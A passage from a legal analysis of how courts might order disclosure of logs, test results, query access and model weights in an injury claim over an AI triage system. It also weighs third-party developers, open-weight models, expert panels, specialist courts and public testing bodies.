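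The adversarial principle supports the third stage if the developer relies on its tests in court. If the developer files nothing, the family have to rely on equality of arms and on *Baljak*. The judge could leave the emails about what the developer knew out of the order if the claim did not depend on fault, as under the Product Liability Directive.

Query access lets both parties take an effective part in an examination that is likely to decide the case. The judge could fairly leave it out if the developer's recorded results already gave a failure rate for the right version and the family's adviser had been able to check them. A court may refuse an expert when the answer is already available, as *Kmetijsko Gospodarstvo Lendava D.D. v. Slovenia* (2026) shows. In that case, an injured worker had sued a company after a criminal court convicted one of its employees over the accident. The civil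 courts refused the company's request for a safety expert because the criminal judgment had established the relevant facts and bound them on whether the conduct was unlawful. The company's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights failed. A judge could not refuse the triage family for that reason, because no court has yet examined the system.

Disclosure of the weights is the easiest stage to leave out. Without the weights, the family would still have the log, the test results and a measured failure rate, and no Strasbourg judgment discussed here requires more. Refusing to disclose them would be unfair only in the unusual case where the decision depended on something nobody could learn without them.

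### If the developer is not a party

If the family sue only the hospital, the disclosure duty in the EU's Product Liability Directive would not apply to the developer, because it covers only defendants. EU competition law, by contrast, requires states to let courts order third parties as well as defendants to disclose evidence in certain damages cases, as Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases* explains. The model rules would extend that power to civil cases generally, if the evidence is necessary.

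The family could get much of the second-stage material from the hospital. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a financial firm that uses another company's AI assistant. The firm can collect its prompts, its logs and the database the assistant consults, but not the weights or the training data. A hospital may be in a similar position, depending on its contract with the developer.

The order against the developer should be narrower than one against a defendant. The developer would have a chance to object before any disclosure, and it would recover its reasonable costs. Cen, Ismael and Zheng would let a judge treat several companies that jointly control the evidence as one party. That makes sense when measuring what the family lack, but not when choosing a sanction. Presuming a defect because the developer refused to cooperate would punish the hospital for the developer's conduct, so a daily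 fine on the developer would be fairer. A presumption against the hospital would be justified only if its contract entitled it to the records and it did not try to get them.

If the developer is abroad, the court may have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on taking evidence in other countries, or the family may have to apply to an American court. Adding the developer as a defendant will often be simpler, if the law still allows it.

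### If anyone can run the model

Now suppose the hospital built the triage system on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The family's expert could download the same file, check its hash against the hospital's copy and start testing without permission. Trade secrecy would no longer be a reason to withhold the weights. The expert might need to rent a powerful server, but three days at €25 an hour would cost €1,800.

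Even so, the expert could easily test the wrong system, because the hospital may have trained the model further on its own patients, compressed it to run on cheaper machines, or added a system prompt and a database. The family would still need the log, the settings and the altered weights, all of which the hospital would hold. The judge should therefore direct most of the order at the hospital and ask the original developer only for unpublished test results.

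When the judge applies the three-part test, the baseline should include only what the family do not already have. Access to a model that anyone can download carries almost no risk for its developer, and dividing by a risk close to zero gives an enormous ratio. If the judge counted such access in the baseline, every request for logs or reports would fail by comparison.

The claimant is worst placed where no organisation ran the model. Someone who follows medical advice from a model on their own laptop may hold all the evidence of its output, if the software saved it, but they would not have the developer's internal tests. If the developer released the model outside any commercial activity, the claimant might have no product liability claim to support a request for those tests.

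### Standing panels, specialist courts and public testing bodies

Few people can do the work that this order gives to the expert. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field lacks mature standards, tools and trained investigators, and nobody has yet evaluated the procedure they propose on a body of real cases. Without expert help, a court may decide against whichever party cannot explain its system. Custers describes a Dutch case from 2020 in which Eindhoven had used risk profiles to choose addresses for fraud checks. The city could not explain its method well enough, so the court could not rule out discrimination and concluded that the city had obtained its evidence unlawfully. This protected the resident, but Custers objects that the same approach would be unfair to a city that gave a sound explanation the judges could not follow.

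A standing panel of vetted experts would save each court from searching for its own. It would have to check experts' ties to developers, which the existing registers do not do, and it would need steady funding. England and Wales had a council that registered forensic practitioners, but it closed when its government funding ended.

Custers also discusses expert judges, who decide cases alongside legally trained judges. They could spot a weak explanation immediately. But the parties could not question what an engineer sitting as a judge tells the other judges in private, as they can question a court's expert and comment on a draft report. Expert judges would therefore be more useful for assessing the court expert's report than as a substitute for it.

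Specialist courts, such as the Technology and Construction Court in London, gain experience with each case. Critics whom Custers cites worry that judges in such courts are more open to political and economic influence, and that interest groups find it easier to operate there. Setting up these courts may also require legal reform, money and training, which would be hard to justify while AI injury claims are still rare in most countries.

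Public testing bodies already have some of the necessary skills. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and Ezell and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for investigating serious incidents, including supervised work at the developer's premises. But testing a model before release is different from reconstructing what it did to one patient. A body that depends on developers' cooperation may also hesitate to embarrass them. If the body had already tested the triage model and found no problem, it would be judging its own work when it investigated the incident.

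A public custodian would avoid most of these problems. It would store frozen versions, check hashes and provide secure machines, while each court appointed its own experts to design the tests and interpret the results. It would need far fewer specialists than a testing body and would give no opinion that could favour either side. Developers could share the cost through a fixed levy, so none could threaten to withdraw its money during a case.
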